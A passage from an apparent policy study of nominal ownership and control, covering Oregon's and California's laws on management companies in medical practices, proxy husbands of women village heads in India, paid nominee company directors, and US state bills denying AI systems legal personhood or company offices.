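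The method depends on features that few of the businesses in Thailand or the Philippines share. An airline cannot fly without a certificate, so it has to submit its contracts to the department and wait for a decision. It has a handful of large competitors that can afford lawyers to challenge it. A later change in ownership can lead to another review, and the department can revoke the airline's authority if the airline breaks the conditions.

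A restaurant on Koh Samui needs no such certificate and has no rival willing to spend months reading its papers. If 100 officials each reviewed one company a week, they would need almost 23 years to get through Thailand's 118,016 companies with minority foreign shareholders, and the review of Virgin America took far longer than a week. For most businesses, officials would have to use a simpler test, such as Thailand's bank-statement check, to choose the few companies worth a full review. They would also need a way to make those companies hand over their contracts. The American department could do so because it had the power to refuse to let Virgin America fly.

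## American medical practices: doctors who own in name and companies that manage

Most American states limit who may own a medical practice, but doctors can usually open one without showing officials its contracts, whereas an airline has to do so before it can fly.

In its strict form, the corporate practice of medicine doctrine allows only licensed professionals to own a medical practice, employ doctors to treat patients or direct medical decisions. About two-thirds of the states have some version of it, according to Mondaq's *Congress Introduces The Stop Corporate Takeovers Of Physicians Act Of 2026* (2026). The rules come from licensing statutes, court rulings and the opinions of state attorneys general. Their strictness and enforcement vary widely, and many states exempt hospitals.

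The doctrine is meant to protect patients, because a company that has to earn a return for investors might press doctors to see more patients in an hour or to order the tests that pay best. In Oregon the rule dates from 1947, when the state Supreme Court banned corporations from owning medical practices or employing physicians, according to the preamble to the first draft of the legislature's *Senate Bill 951* (2025).

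Oregon's formal test, set out in Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 58 — Professional Corporations*, long required doctors licensed in the state to hold a majority of each class of voting shares, most of the board seats, and every office except secretary and treasurer. A doctor could give a proxy only to another doctor who held shares, or to a lawyer. But the doctor who owned the practice could also be an employee of the company that ran it. Jefferson Public Radio's *Oregon lawmakers vote to block rising corporate ownership of medical clinics* (2025) reports that Ben Bowman, the legislator who led the effort to change the law, said such owners sometimes had never visited the clinic and often lived in another state.

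### How investors run a practice they cannot own

Suppose an investment fund wants to buy a clinic from five dermatologists. It cannot own the clinic, so it sets up a management company, called a management services organization (MSO). The MSO buys everything that does not require a medical licence, such as the lease, the equipment and the brand, and takes on the receptionists and billing staff. The practice keeps the doctors and the right to treat patients, and one cooperative doctor becomes its only shareholder. Lawyers call this the "friendly physician" model. National Law Review's *Proposed Federal CPOM Legislation* describes the split between practice and management company as the typical structure for such deals.

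Under a management contract, often for 20 years or more, the management company runs the practice's daily operations, including payroll, billing, recruitment and scheduling.

The management fee moves most of the practice's profit to the management company. Suppose the practice collects $10 million a year from patients and insurers and pays its doctors $4.5 million. The management company spends $3.5 million on staff, rent and supplies and charges the practice a fee of $5.4 million. The company makes a profit of $1.9 million, and $100,000 stays in the practice. If the five dermatologists had kept the business, the whole $2 million would have been theirs, but unlike Ms Tamm, they received a real price for giving it up. Some states restrict the sharing of medical fees with people who are not doctors, so the management fee there may have to be a fixed sum instead of a percentage.

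The management company also lends the practice money to pay its doctors while the practice waits for insurers to pay. The loan does not itself transfer any ownership rights, but a practice that owes its manager several million dollars cannot easily hire a different one.

The last document, a share transfer agreement, takes away the owner's right to sell. Ropes & Gray (2025), a law firm, explains that these agreements keep a practice open if its owner dies or becomes disabled. In many friendly-physician practices, they also let the management company require the owner to sell at any time, for a nominal price, to another doctor of its choice. Because the company can replace an owner who votes against it, it does not need a proxy. Like Alibaba, it can choose the next registered owner but cannot become the owner itself.

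A management company with these contracts generally has to include the practice in its accounts as a VIE, under the same American rule that applies to Alibaba. Teladoc Health, a telemedicine company listed in New York, relies on doctor-owned groups to treat its patients and reports those groups as VIEs in its annual filings.

Consolidating a practice's accounts does not prove that the management company breaks the corporate practice of medicine doctrine, because the accounting test concerns financial results, not treatment. A company could control a practice's billing and insurance contracts, and so have to consolidate it, while the doctors decided every treatment. The main dispute is whether control of the business can be kept separate from control of treatment in practice.

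### Envision and the courts

In December 2021, a physician group sued Envision Healthcare in California after Envision took over the contract at Placentia Linda Hospital. Envision, a staffing company then owned by the investment firm KKR, supplied doctors to hospital emergency departments. The physician group belonged to the American Academy of Emergency Medicine, an association that campaigns for independent practices. According to the association's page *Envision Lawsuit*, the group accused Envision of unlawfully influencing clinical decisions, controlling doctors' billing and using restrictive covenants.

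In May 2022 a federal court refused to dismiss the case. The plaintiff was a competitor of Envision, according to the legal publisher JD Supra. The complainants in the Globalive, Palawan and Virgin America disputes were also competitors of the companies they challenged. Envision filed for bankruptcy in May 2023, which halted the proceedings. The parties settled in 2024, and Envision withdrew from California. The association celebrated, but the court never ruled on whether the structure was legal. Watkins, Saran and Ivey (2024), in *Friendly PC Model Survives in California After Envision Healthcare Litigation Settlement*, told clients that the case would not lead directly to a statewide ban.

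In New York, insurers refused to pay a practice that scanned people injured in car accidents. Its registered owner was a radiologist, Andrew Carothers, but the insurers argued that two people without medical licences controlled it. The practice had paid one of them, through his leasing companies, far more than the market price for its scanners and premises. A jury sided with the insurers. In 2019 the state's highest court upheld the verdict in *Carothers v. Progressive*, ruling that insurers did not have to prove fraud if they showed that people who were not doctors controlled the practice.

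In Texas, by contrast, doctors failed to have a management contract they had signed declared void. In *McCoy v. FemPartners* (2015), an appeals court enforced the contract, which reserved medical decisions to the doctors. Doctors who challenge their own contract have to explain why they signed it, a difficulty the New York insurers did not face. The insurers also had evidence of how the business ran and a financial reason to collect it.

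### What investor ownership does to prices and care

Private equity firms buy companies with money from large investors and usually aim to sell them within a few years. In a 2022 article in *JAMA Health Forum*, Yashaswini Singh and colleagues compared 578 dermatology, eye and digestive-disease practices that such firms had bought with 2,874 similar independent ones. After the purchases, the amount insurers allowed for each claim rose 11% more at the acquired practices than at the others. The acquired practices also saw more new patients and billed more long visits, which could mean either better access or more aggressive billing.

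Ambar La Forgia and colleagues, in *JAMA Internal Medicine* (2022), compared hospitals and surgery centres that handed their anaesthesia services to a management company between 2012 and 2017 with others that did not. Payments rose by 16.5% more at those that did. The increase was 26% where private equity had invested in the company and about 13% where it had not, so part of the rise seems to come from management companies whoever owns them. A company that negotiates for many practices can demand more from insurers. Investors often build that position deliberately by buying one practice in an area and then adding neighbouring ones, as the Institute for Health Policy and Leadership (2026) describes.

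There is less evidence on care in doctors' practices. The best-known study, by Sneha Kannan and colleagues in *JAMA* (2023), is about hospitals. It compared 51 hospitals bought by private equity firms with 259 others and found that infections, falls and other harms acquired in hospital rose about 25% among Medicare patients at the acquired hospitals, relative to the others. Deaths in hospital did not increase. Hospitals seldom need a friendly physician as nominal owner, so the study is weak evidence about the contracts described here.

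None of these studies isolates the effect of the contract structure, because some investor-owned practices are in states without the doctrine and independent practices also hire managers. The studies also could not randomize which practices were sold, so those that sold may have differed from the others in ways that matching did not capture.

Hannon (2026), writing for a free-market policy group, argues in *California's Targeting of Private Equity Looks More Like Misplaced Anger* that the evidence tying private equity and management companies to rising costs is weak, and that mergers among hospitals are a likelier cause. This is compatible with the studies of prices, because private equity firms own practices that account for about 6.5% of American doctors, according to *How the PeaceHealth physician dispute became a national test for corporate medicine*, from Becker's, a health-industry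 publisher. If all those practices raised their prices by 11%, the average price across all doctors would rise by roughly 0.7%. The national effect can be small even if the effect is large for a patient whose only local dermatologist has sold the practice.

### The case for management companies

Running a practice requires money and skills that medical schools do not teach. A practice has to buy equipment, protect patient records and negotiate with much larger insurers. When owners retire, younger doctors may not have the money to buy them out. Surgery centres told Oregon's legislators that restrictions would drive investment out of the state. Amazon, which owns the clinic chain One Medical, also opposed the change. In 2024 one of its executives argued that Amazon's billing service gave doctors more time with patients. David Millstein, a lawyer who has fought such companies, replied that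 doctors had always been able to hire billing firms (*Attack of the Straw Doctors*, The American Prospect, 2024).

Millstein's point is strong against the claim that doctors need a manager who controls the practice, since a billing firm does not have to choose its client's shareholder. It is weaker when applied to investors, because someone who pays several million dollars for a clinic's business will want some protection if the doctor who owns the practice dies or leaves. Without a share transfer agreement, the investor could own a building and a brand but have no doctors.

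*In Oregon, doctors win fight to stop corporate control of practices* (Olgin, 2026) quotes Erin Fuse Brown, a professor at Brown University, who describes the deal as "basically money for control". The owners and managers usually reply that they control only the business side. But business decisions about staffing levels and appointment lengths also affect treatment. For example, a manager who allows ten minutes for each patient limits what a doctor can find out before prescribing, even without telling her what to prescribe.

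### Oregon's list of forbidden terms

Oregon's Senate Bill 951 became law in June 2025. It kept the share count and added bans on the terms that had made the count easy to meet on paper. The legislature amended the main section almost at once, and the amended text appears in Oregon Legislature's *House Bill 3410* (2025). A management company may not do any of the following to a practice it manages, and the same bans cover its shareholders, directors, officers, employees and contractors:

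- own or control a majority of the practice's shares;
- vote the practice's shares by proxy;
- control or restrict the sale of its shares or assets, apart from some listed exceptions;
- issue new shares in it or cause it to issue them;
- pay dividends from its shares;
- buy a majority of its shares or finance someone else's purchase of them;
- exercise de facto control over it in a way that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care.

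The ban on majority ownership is aimed at the friendly physician. Reed Smith (2025) explains that it stops a management company from contracting with a practice whose only owner is a doctor the company employs. The ban on issuing shares stops a manager from diluting the owner's stake. If a practice had 100 shares and the manager could have it issue 900 more to a second doctor, the original owner would be left with 10% without having sold any shares.

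Under the de facto control clause, the management company may not, for example, have the final say over hiring, pay and work schedules for clinicians, staffing levels, the time a doctor may spend with a patient, diagnostic codes, clinical standards, billing policies, prices or contracts with insurers. It may advise on these matters and do the related paperwork. This is an actual-control test, so someone has to judge whether the company is advising or deciding. The other six bans are easier to apply because an official or judge can look for the forbidden term in the contracts.

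The Oregon law does not limit the management fee, so the company in the clinic example could still take $5.4 million of the $10 million. But an owner who is free to vote and cannot be forced out has some chance of renegotiating the fee, as Ms Tamm would have had without the proxy and the option.

Exceptions weaken the ban on controlling share sales. A share transfer agreement may still take effect if the owner dies, becomes disabled, loses her licence or faces a felony charge, or if the practice or its owner breaches the management contract. National Law Review points out that the manager may not keep a right to remove the owner purely at its own discretion. But a manager could write a contract with so many obligations that the owner is likely to breach one eventually.

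The law exempts the management of hospitals and their clinics, nursing homes and many mental-health and addiction services. Telemedicine companies without a clinic in the state are exempt only from the bans on majority ownership and proxies. A practice that owns most of its management company is also exempt, because its doctors control the manager. The hospital exemption covers the largest employers. A study cited by Becker's found that groups owned by health systems staffed 33% of emergency visits, compared with nearly a quarter for groups owned by private equity.

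The law voids any forbidden term, and a doctor or practice that loses money because of one can sue the management company for damages, including punitive damages. It also voids most agreements that stop doctors from joining a competitor or criticising the management company, with exceptions for some doctors who own part of the business, among others. Without such agreements, doctors can leave and take their patients with them, which gives the company a reason to listen to its doctors.

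Companies and practices formed after the law took effect have had to comply with its main section since 1 January 2026. Those that already existed have until 1 January 2029.

### California's narrower law

California's SB 351, which also took effect on 1 January 2026, restricts private equity groups and hedge funds involved in any way with a medical or dental practice, but does not change the ownership structure. These investors may not interfere with a doctor's judgement about tests, referrals or the overall care of a patient. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, lists other powers they may not hold, such as setting the terms of insurance contracts, making coding and billing decisions, choosing medical equipment, and hiring or dismissing doctors based on clinical competence. Their contracts may not stop doctors from competing after they leave or from speaking about the quality of care.

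Most of these rules were already in the state medical board's guidance, according to McDermott, another law firm. Putting them in a statute gave the attorney general clear power to seek court orders and recover legal costs. The law exempts passive investors, lenders, hospitals and public agencies. It probably doesn't cover a management company owned by an insurer or a retailer either, since neither kind of owner is mainly in the business of raising and returning investors' capital.

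California's SB 351 does not specifically ban the friendly physician, the proxy or the share transfer agreement, although NPR's *Oregon ER doctors win a 'David and Goliath' battle against a national company* (2026) calls it similar to Oregon's law. In California a fund can still choose who owns the practice, provided it keeps out of the decisions the law lists. Enforcing this limit requires evidence of what happened inside the clinic, whereas an Oregon court can strike out a share transfer agreement after reading it.

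### The first test, in Eugene

In February 2026 PeaceHealth, a non-profit hospital group, decided to replace Eugene Emergency Physicians, which had staffed its emergency departments in Lane County, Oregon, since 1991. It chose ApolloMD, a staffing company based in Georgia. A new practice, Lane Emergency Physicians, registered in Oregon that month to hold the contract. Its only owner was a doctor, Johne Philip Chapman. ApolloMD's chief executive, Yogin Patel, told legislators that Chapman would make all the clinical decisions and that ApolloMD would provide only administrative support, according to KLCC's *Lane County physicians sue to block PeaceHealth deal with staffing company* (2026).

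The local doctors sued in March, and federal judge Mustafa Kasubhai heard nearly 30 hours of testimony and argument. Chapman testified that he lived in Illinois, had no plans to move, and had no written contract with PeaceHealth or ApolloMD. He often could not explain how the companies fit together. Asking about the missing contracts, the judge said to him, "You own LEP. Why aren't you demanding?", according to KLCC's *'Defies logic:' U.S. District judge fumes over testimony* (2026).

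The judge found that the lack of written contracts had let ApolloMD conceal its control of the new practice, and said that Patel and Chapman had been dishonest under oath. According to Lookout Eugene-Springfield (2026), he added that a management company could operate lawfully in Oregon but that this one had not. PeaceHealth then dropped ApolloMD on 6 May and agreed to keep the local group. The judge had not yet ruled on whether to block the deal, so his findings are oral remarks and not a written precedent. ApolloMD says it does not interfere with how its doctors practise.

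The result came faster than in the Chinachem or Virgin America cases, but it owed a good deal to pressure on the hospital. All 41 local clinicians had pledged not to work for ApolloMD for at least 90 days, and the state's governor had asked PeaceHealth to pause. The hospital might have given way under the old law as well.

Two points in the wording of the law also remain untested. It defines a management company as one that provides services "under a written agreement", so a company without one could argue that it is not covered. It gives the right to claim damages to doctors and practices that have a management contract with the company. In Eugene that would have been Chapman, who did not want to sue. The doctors who sued were the displaced competitors, and they asked the court for a declaration and an injunction rather than damages.

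Other legislatures have acted without waiting for a ruling. The *2026 State Healthcare Policy Review* from the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, a group critical of private equity investors, reports nine new laws on private equity in healthcare in six states this year. In September, members of Congress introduced a federal bill modelled on Oregon's law. It would apply to existing arrangements after one year, while Oregon allows them until 2029. According to Mondaq's analysis, *Stop Corporate Takeovers Of Physicians Act Of 2026*, the bill is unlikely to advance in the current Congress.

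## Offices held in name: women village heads in India and paid company directors

Some laws restrict who may hold an office. American law requires an airline's president to be a US citizen, and India reserves the leadership of many village councils for women. Company law creates a demand for directors, because companies must have them and some countries require one to live there. A woman elected to head an Indian village, or a person paid to sit on a company's board, may sign the papers while someone else makes the decisions.

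### Reserved seats and the husbands behind them

India has elected councils, called panchayats, at the village, block (a group of villages) and district levels. The 73rd constitutional amendment, passed in 1992, reserves at least a third of the seats and at least a third of the council head posts for women. Twenty-one states and two territories have since raised the share to half. More than 1.5 million elected representatives are women, or 46.6% of the total, according to the Ministry of Panchayati Raj's *Transforming Women's Representation and Role in Panchayati Raj Institutions* (2025).

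Officials quickly enforce the formal rule that a woman must hold a reserved office. In December 2026 a man won a village headship in Rajasthan that was reserved for a woman. The district administration suspended the official who had declared him the winner, and the state's election commission opened an inquiry, according to The New Indian Express' *Man elected sarpanch from women-reserved seat in Rajasthan; returning officer suspended* (2026).

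The rule has much less effect on what happens after a woman wins. The village head is called the sarpanch or pradhan, depending on the state, and a husband who runs the council in his wife's place is called a sarpanch pati (*pati* is Hindi for "husband"). Sometimes a son or father-in-law runs it instead. The practice is familiar enough to be the premise of the television series *Panchayat*, in which a village calls a man its head although voters elected his wife, as Governance Now's *What women's reservation has really changed* (2026) describes.

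The Hindi newspaper Patrika explains how this usually works. The family decides before the election that the wife will hold the seat and the husband will run the council. Her name and picture appear in the campaign. Afterwards he speaks at meetings, approves building work and takes files to the block office, where officials get used to dealing with him. She signs documents that require it. In one village in Haryana, a husband took the oath of office for his wife.

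Unlike Halden in the ferry example, the husband has no contract. He cannot dismiss his wife or transfer her office to someone else, and he needs her signature. His influence comes from her position in the family. According to the ministry's report, most elected women don't own a vehicle and rely on relatives to get to meetings, and many don't control their household's money. A woman who decides to run the council herself may have to defy her family.

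### The 2025 advisory report

In 2023 a non-profit organisation asked the Supreme Court to deal with the practice. The court referred the matter to the Ministry of Panchayati Raj, which set up an advisory committee under Sushil Kumar, a retired senior civil servant. The committee consulted 14 states and reported in February 2025.

In Maal, a block in Lucknow district, the committee found that women headed 30 of the 67 village councils, but only two or three of them attended block meetings. Male relatives represented the rest. A woman also headed the block council, but her husband chaired the meetings for her. In Atari, a village in the same block, the woman who headed the council ran it herself. She let husbands advise their wives at home and accompany them to meetings, but not speak for them.

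A study of 16 states, commissioned by the ministry for the committee, found the practice more common in the Hindi-speaking north and centre than in the south and north-east. It was almost non-existent in Kerala. The study credited women's self-help groups, whose members save and borrow together and so gain experience of meetings and handling money before they stand for office.

Most states had no law against acting as a proxy, and several of those that did punished the elected woman. Karnataka can disqualify her after a complaint that someone is acting for her, and Uttarakhand has a similar rule. Boston University's *Institutional Practices, Not Power-Hungry Husbands, Are the Biggest Problem Facing Female Leaders* reports that Rajasthan passed a law in 2020 to remove women who let their husbands wield power. Punjab instead banned male relatives from official meetings, but the committee found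 enforcement weak. Relatives wrote out answers in advance or sent them by phone during the meeting.

The committee called for "exemplary penalties" in proven cases, without setting amounts. It suggested fines for male relatives, prosecutions, and a bond that a relative would forfeit if he interfered. It also proposed women's watchdog committees, an ombudsperson who could impose minor penalties, and a confidential helpline with rewards for people who report proxies. Some participants in its workshops wanted biometric attendance checks.

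Penalizing the husband makes more sense than removing the wife, because a woman who could lose her office has a reason to hide the arrangement. But someone would still have to decide when his advice becomes control, the same difficulty Oregon faces with its ban on de facto control of medical practices. Attendance checks are easier to run and would have exposed the absences in Maal, but not the relatives in Punjab who sent answers by phone.

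The committee also suggested that from 2030 states might require village heads to have a minimum level of schooling, so that they would depend less on relatives. The same report says that the schooling rules in Haryana and Rajasthan restrict women's entry into politics, so this proposal could keep women out of office.

The national government accepted the report and in April 2025 set up a task force to plan how states could carry out its recommendations. The government can do little alone, because village councils are a state responsibility. Hindustan Times' *Women are elected, husbands govern* reports that in July 2026 the ministry told Parliament that proxies remained a real problem but gave no figures on how common they were. The ministry also reported training 3,414,342 women representatives since 2022. That is more than twice the number of women in office, so the total must include women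 who have left office or attended more than once.

### How common are proxies?

No national survey has settled whether men take over women's seats. *Family Politics*, by Huidobro, Prillaman and Singhania, describes the evidence that they do as widespread but qualitative.

For *Who Actually Governs?*, Heinze, Brulé and Chauchard surveyed 320 village councils in three districts of Maharashtra, in western India, in 2020 and 2021. At each election the state reserves the headship for women in a randomly chosen half of its councils, so differences between reserved and open councils should come from the reservation itself. For each council, the researchers interviewed the head, the main official and six well-informed villagers. They also watched the head, her deputy and the official hold a group discussion, to see how much the head took part.

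On all eight measures, heads in reserved seats played a smaller part in decisions than heads in open seats, or others thought they did. The gap ranged from 10 to 27 percentage points. Every head in a reserved seat was a woman, as were 22.5% of the heads in open seats.

The number of women who are proxies with no say at all could be lower or higher than these gaps suggest. A gap of 27 points means that about 27 more heads per 100 councils were sidelined on that measure than in open councils. Some sidelined heads may still make some decisions, which would make the number lower. But men in open seats can also be figureheads for a local boss, which narrows the gap and could hide some of the women who have no say.

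Husbands are only part of the explanation. Women in reserved seats were on average younger, less educated, less experienced and less well connected than other heads. The researchers also saw male officials ignore women at meetings and refuse to give them budgets or chequebooks. In one district, 54% of deputy heads said it was socially acceptable for someone else to do the head's work, and 65% thought senior officials would be unlikely to punish it. Among the councils' main officials, 21% found it acceptable, but 85% thought punishment unlikely.

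Brulé, Chauchard and Heinze argue in *Are husbands the problem?* that power-hungry husbands are not the only cause of women's difficulties in office. For example, if an official refuses to give a village head her council's chequebook, fining her husband will not help her much.

### What reserved headships changed

Raghabendra Chattopadhyay and Esther Duflo published the best-known study of reserved headships in *Econometrica* in 2004. They compared 265 councils in West Bengal and Rajasthan, where villages were chosen for reservation effectively at random. Women in both states complained about drinking water more often than men did. In West Bengal, villages with a reserved headship had about 24 new or repaired drinking-water facilities, compared with about 15 in other villages. In Rajasthan, they had between two and three more than other villages.

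The results for roads followed the same pattern. In West Bengal, where women often asked for better roads, villages with reserved headships had roads in better condition. In Rajasthan, where men asked for them more often, roads in villages with reserved headships were slightly worse. If husbands had made all the decisions based on their own preferences, spending should not have moved towards what women wanted.

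In a 2009 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Lori Beaman and colleagues played villagers in West Bengal the same recorded speech by a village leader, read by either a man or a woman. In villages where the headship had never been reserved for a woman, men rated the leader as less effective when the voice was a woman's. This bias disappeared in villages that had had a reserved headship, although people there still said they preferred male leaders. Women were also more likely to stand for open seats and win them where the headship had been reserved at the two previous elections.

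In *Science* in 2012, Beaman and another group of colleagues reported on 8,453 interviews with adolescents and their parents in 495 villages. Parents and adolescents generally had lower ambitions for girls than for boys, but among adolescents the gap was 32% smaller in villages that had been assigned a woman head for two terms than in villages that had never been assigned one. In the two-term villages, the gap in education between boys and girls had also closed, and girls spent less time on housework. The researchers found no improvement in young women's job opportunities, so they thought the women heads had mainly served as role models.

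Pranab Bardhan, Dilip Mookherjee and Monica Parra Torrado found in 2010 that reserving village headships for women in West Bengal did not bring more benefits to households headed by women, and that low-caste households did worse. Rachel Brulé told the Indian development publication IDR that women's representation had improved the enforcement of women's economic rights but had also provoked a backlash.

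### How a partly held office can matter

The Maharashtra study is consistent with the earlier ones, because a woman can have less influence than a male head and still have more than women had before. The studies also measured different things in different states, about 20 years apart.

An average can also hide a mixture of figureheads and real leaders. If 40 of every 100 women in reserved headships were complete figureheads whose councils spent money as men's councils do, the other 60 would each have to add 15 water facilities to produce West Bengal's average increase of nine.

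Even a woman village head who leaves most of the work to her husband may change a few decisions. Other women may find it easier to complain to her than to a male head. Her husband also needs her signature, so she can object to a project she dislikes, and he may consider her views to avoid an argument. In West Bengal, women in reserved headships were much more likely than other heads to say that their spouse helped them, but spending still moved towards what women had asked for.

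The effect on girls' ambitions may depend even less on who makes the decisions, because girls can see a woman heading the council without knowing what happens at home. But men's opinions of women leaders also improved, which would be surprising if most of the women they had seen held office in name only.

### Whether women gain independence with time

Women seem to get better at running a council with experience. Farzana Afridi, Vegard Iversen and M.R. Sharan studied a large public employment programme in Andhra Pradesh and reported in *Economic Development and Cultural Change* that villages with headships reserved for women had more waste and leakage at first. They blamed the heads' inexperience and officials who took advantage of it. Audit reports showed that management improved as the women gained experience.

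Most women hold the office for only five years, because the reservation moves to other villages at the next election. The ministry's committee reports that reservation led 43% of women representatives to stand for the first time, and that its withdrawal deterred 39% from standing again. The committee recommended reserving each headship for at least two consecutive terms. Its report says in one place that only Tamil Nadu does this and elsewhere names five other states, so the present practice is unclear.

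Some women stay in office without a reserved seat. The head of Hemmanahalli, a village in Karnataka, won her first term in a reserved seat and her second in an open one. Seven of the council's 13 members and its main official are women, and the committee found no proxies there. In Mumbai's city elections, Rikhil Bhavnani found in 2009 that a woman was about five times as likely to win an open ward if it had been reserved at the previous election.

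Rotation lets more villages have a woman head, a benefit to which the committee gives little weight. The studies of voters and girls suggest that villagers' attitudes change even if each woman serves only once. Two terms in the same village would give the head more time to learn, and in West Bengal the strongest effects appeared after two terms. But villages that have not yet had a woman head would wait twice as long for one. The case for two terms is strongest where women rely most on proxies.

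### Directors for hire

A woman who heads a village council has voters, a fixed term and a reason to care how the village is run, while a person paid to lend their name as a company director usually has none of these.

In November 2012 the *Guardian*, the BBC's *Panorama* programme and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published an investigation of paid company directors. They identified 28 people who sat on the boards of more than 21,500 companies, an average of about 770 each. Sarah Petre-Mears, a British woman living on the Caribbean island of Nevis, appeared as a director of more than 1,200. Working 1,840 hours a year, she could have spent about an hour and a half a year on each company.

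The Panama Papers, records leaked from the law firm Mossack Fonseca in 2016, showed the practice on a larger scale. Leticia Montoya, who worked for the firm in Panama, was a director of nearly 11,000 companies. By the same calculation, she had ten minutes a year for each company.

Paid company directors are useful because banks, customers and journalists who look up a company find their names instead of the client's. They can also meet legal requirements for resident directors. In December 2009 Thai officials seized an aircraft carrying weapons from North Korea. It had been leased by a New Zealand company whose director, Lu Zhang, worked at a Burger King in Auckland and was a director of dozens of other companies. New Zealand introduced its resident director requirement only later, but Zhang would have met it.

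Sitting on many boards is not by itself a sign that a director serves in name only. Professional directors in the Cayman Islands serve many investment funds at once, and some read the board papers and question the managers. Since 2014 the territory has required individuals who sit on the boards of 20 or more regulated funds and similar firms to hold a licence.

### Three documents

The 2012 investigation described three documents that let the client keep control. In the first, the director declares that she will act only on the client's instructions. In return, the client usually promises to cover any costs or damages she incurs.

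The second is a general power of attorney. The director signs it for the company, and it authorises the client to open bank accounts, sign contracts and sell property in the company's name. The client no longer needs the director for daily business, and the director may not know what the company does. The public register shows the director's name but not the power of attorney.

The third is the undated letter of resignation that *Signatures for Sale* also described. The client can backdate it to make it appear that she left before a disputed contract.

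The husband of a woman village head in India has nothing like the third document. If she starts to make her own decisions, he has to persuade or pressure her, whereas a client can replace a paid director the same day.

### What the law expects of a paid director

British company law gives nominee directors the same duties as other directors. The Companies Act 2006 requires every director to use independent judgement and to act with reasonable care, skill and diligence. A director may delegate work but must stay informed and supervise it. In *Kuwait Asia Bank v National Mutual Life Nominees* (1991), the Privy Council, which hears final appeals from some Commonwealth countries, held that directors nominated by a bank had to ignore the bank's wishes when they acted for the company.

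A paid director who promises to follow instructions has promised to break her duty to the company. The client's promise to cover her losses is worth little if he disappears, which is likely when the company has been used for fraud. British law extends many directors' duties to a "shadow director", a person whose instructions the board usually follows, so the client can be liable too if he can be identified.

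Courts have sometimes enforced directors' duties. In 1999 the High Court in England disqualified a resident of Sark, a small Channel island, who had been a director of more than 1,300 companies. In *Lexi Holdings v Luqman* (2009), the Court of Appeal held two sisters liable for losses from their brother's thefts because they were directors of his company and had done nothing to supervise him. In Singapore, which also requires a resident director, the High Court in 2017 upheld a four-week prison sentence for Abdul Ghani, who provided company services and served as the local director of firms whose bank accounts had received stolen money.

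Weavering, a Cayman investment fund, collapsed in 2009 after its manager, Magnus Peterson, hid its losses. Its directors were his brother and his stepfather, who had done little more than sign what he sent them. In 2011 a Cayman court ordered them to pay $111 million, the largest award against passive directors. The Court of Appeal overturned it in 2015 because the fund's rules made its directors liable only for wilful neglect or default, and the court did not think their failures had been wilful. British law would not have allowed a company to excuse its directors from liability for negligence in this way.

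Most nominees never face such a case. The usual claimant is a liquidator, who winds up a failed company and tries to recover money for its creditors, and a director who earns a small fee for each company is rarely worth suing. New Zealand prosecuted Lu Zhang for giving false addresses to the company register, which was much easier to prove than a failure to supervise an arms shipment.

Britain's Insolvency Service, which investigates failed companies, disqualified about 1,200 directors in the year to March 2024, or fewer than one for every 4,000 companies on the register. Most cases concerned abuse of pandemic support schemes. The totals do not separate nominees from other directors, but they suggest there was no large campaign against paid nominees.

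The person who signs can still be punished for someone else's decisions. The Indian committee says that some elected women are in jail over mismanaged council funds, and that they had to do executive work that nobody had prepared them for. It does not say how many of them had relatives who controlled the money.

Since November 2025 Britain has required new company directors to verify their identity. The check should stop people from registering invented directors or using a stranger's name without permission, but someone who is knowingly paid to lend their name will pass it.

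## AI-run firms: what a requirement for human owners or officers would secure

Britain's identity check confirms that a company director is a real person. Delaware, where many large American companies register, requires every director of a corporation to be a "natural person" (a human being), so shareholders cannot appoint software. According to Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the same restriction exists across American states.

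A human quota requires a minimum share of a company's owners or officers to be human. Every director of an American corporation must already be human, but shareholders need not be, so one company can own all the shares of another. A limited liability company (LLC) doesn't need a board. Its owners, called members, can run it directly under an operating agreement they write.

### What state laws bar

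Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have laws that prevent government bodies from recognising AI as a legal person, according to SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. Idaho's took effect in July 2022, according to Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker*. Such a law should keep an AI system from owning shares in its own name, but a company can let software make its decisions without anyone recognising the software as a person.

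The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would go further by voiding any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company. AI systems could not legally own, control or hold title to property. The bill would attribute all assets associated with an AI system to "the person responsible" for its development, deployment or operation. Those could be three different companies, and the bill does not rank them. Owners would also have to supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety.

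In April 2026 the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* status page still listed the bill as in committee. Its sponsor, Thad Claggett, chairs the committee that handles AI bills. According to News 5 Cleveland's *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, he said in November that none of the eight bills there was ready for a vote, with a deadline in mid-December. House Bill 469 is probably one of the eight, because one of them would also prevent marriage to AI systems.

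The Missouri House's official summary, *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, describes a bill with a similar ban on AI officers, directors and managers. JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature had passed a bill on AI personhood by 20 April. AI Law Wiki's *Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, but The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) still listed a Tennessee bill as pending in June.

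Oklahoma's House passed its own bill 94 to 2 in March, and a Senate committee approved it, but it seems to have gone no further. In June, HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI regulation. James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026) reports that a Kentucky legislator plans a bill that would also stop people from using AI as a shield against criminal liability.

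The sponsors mostly want a human to answer for any harm. Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026) reports that Cody Maynard, who wrote Oklahoma's bill, gave the example of a company that blames a crash on the AI in its self-driving car. Claggett told News From The States that courts must find that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind". The Regulatory Review objects that these laws permanently settle AI's legal status while research on AI cognition continues.

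Someone can be answerable for a company without controlling it, as paid directors are. The Ohio bill also sets no minimum percentage of human shareholders. An AI system that cannot own property cannot own shares, but a minimum would still matter if a shareholder were a company that no human owned.

### A company without members

Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued since 2014 that American law may already allow a company with no human owner. *Human Indignity* (Yampolskiy, 2018) quotes legal scholar Lynn LoPucki's summary of the argument. A person forms an LLC as its only member, signs an operating agreement under which the LLC will do whatever a particular computer program decides, and then withdraws. If the LLC survives her departure, it can own property and make contracts with no human member. Because the legal person is the LLC rather than the program, a law that denies personhood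 to AI might not affect it.

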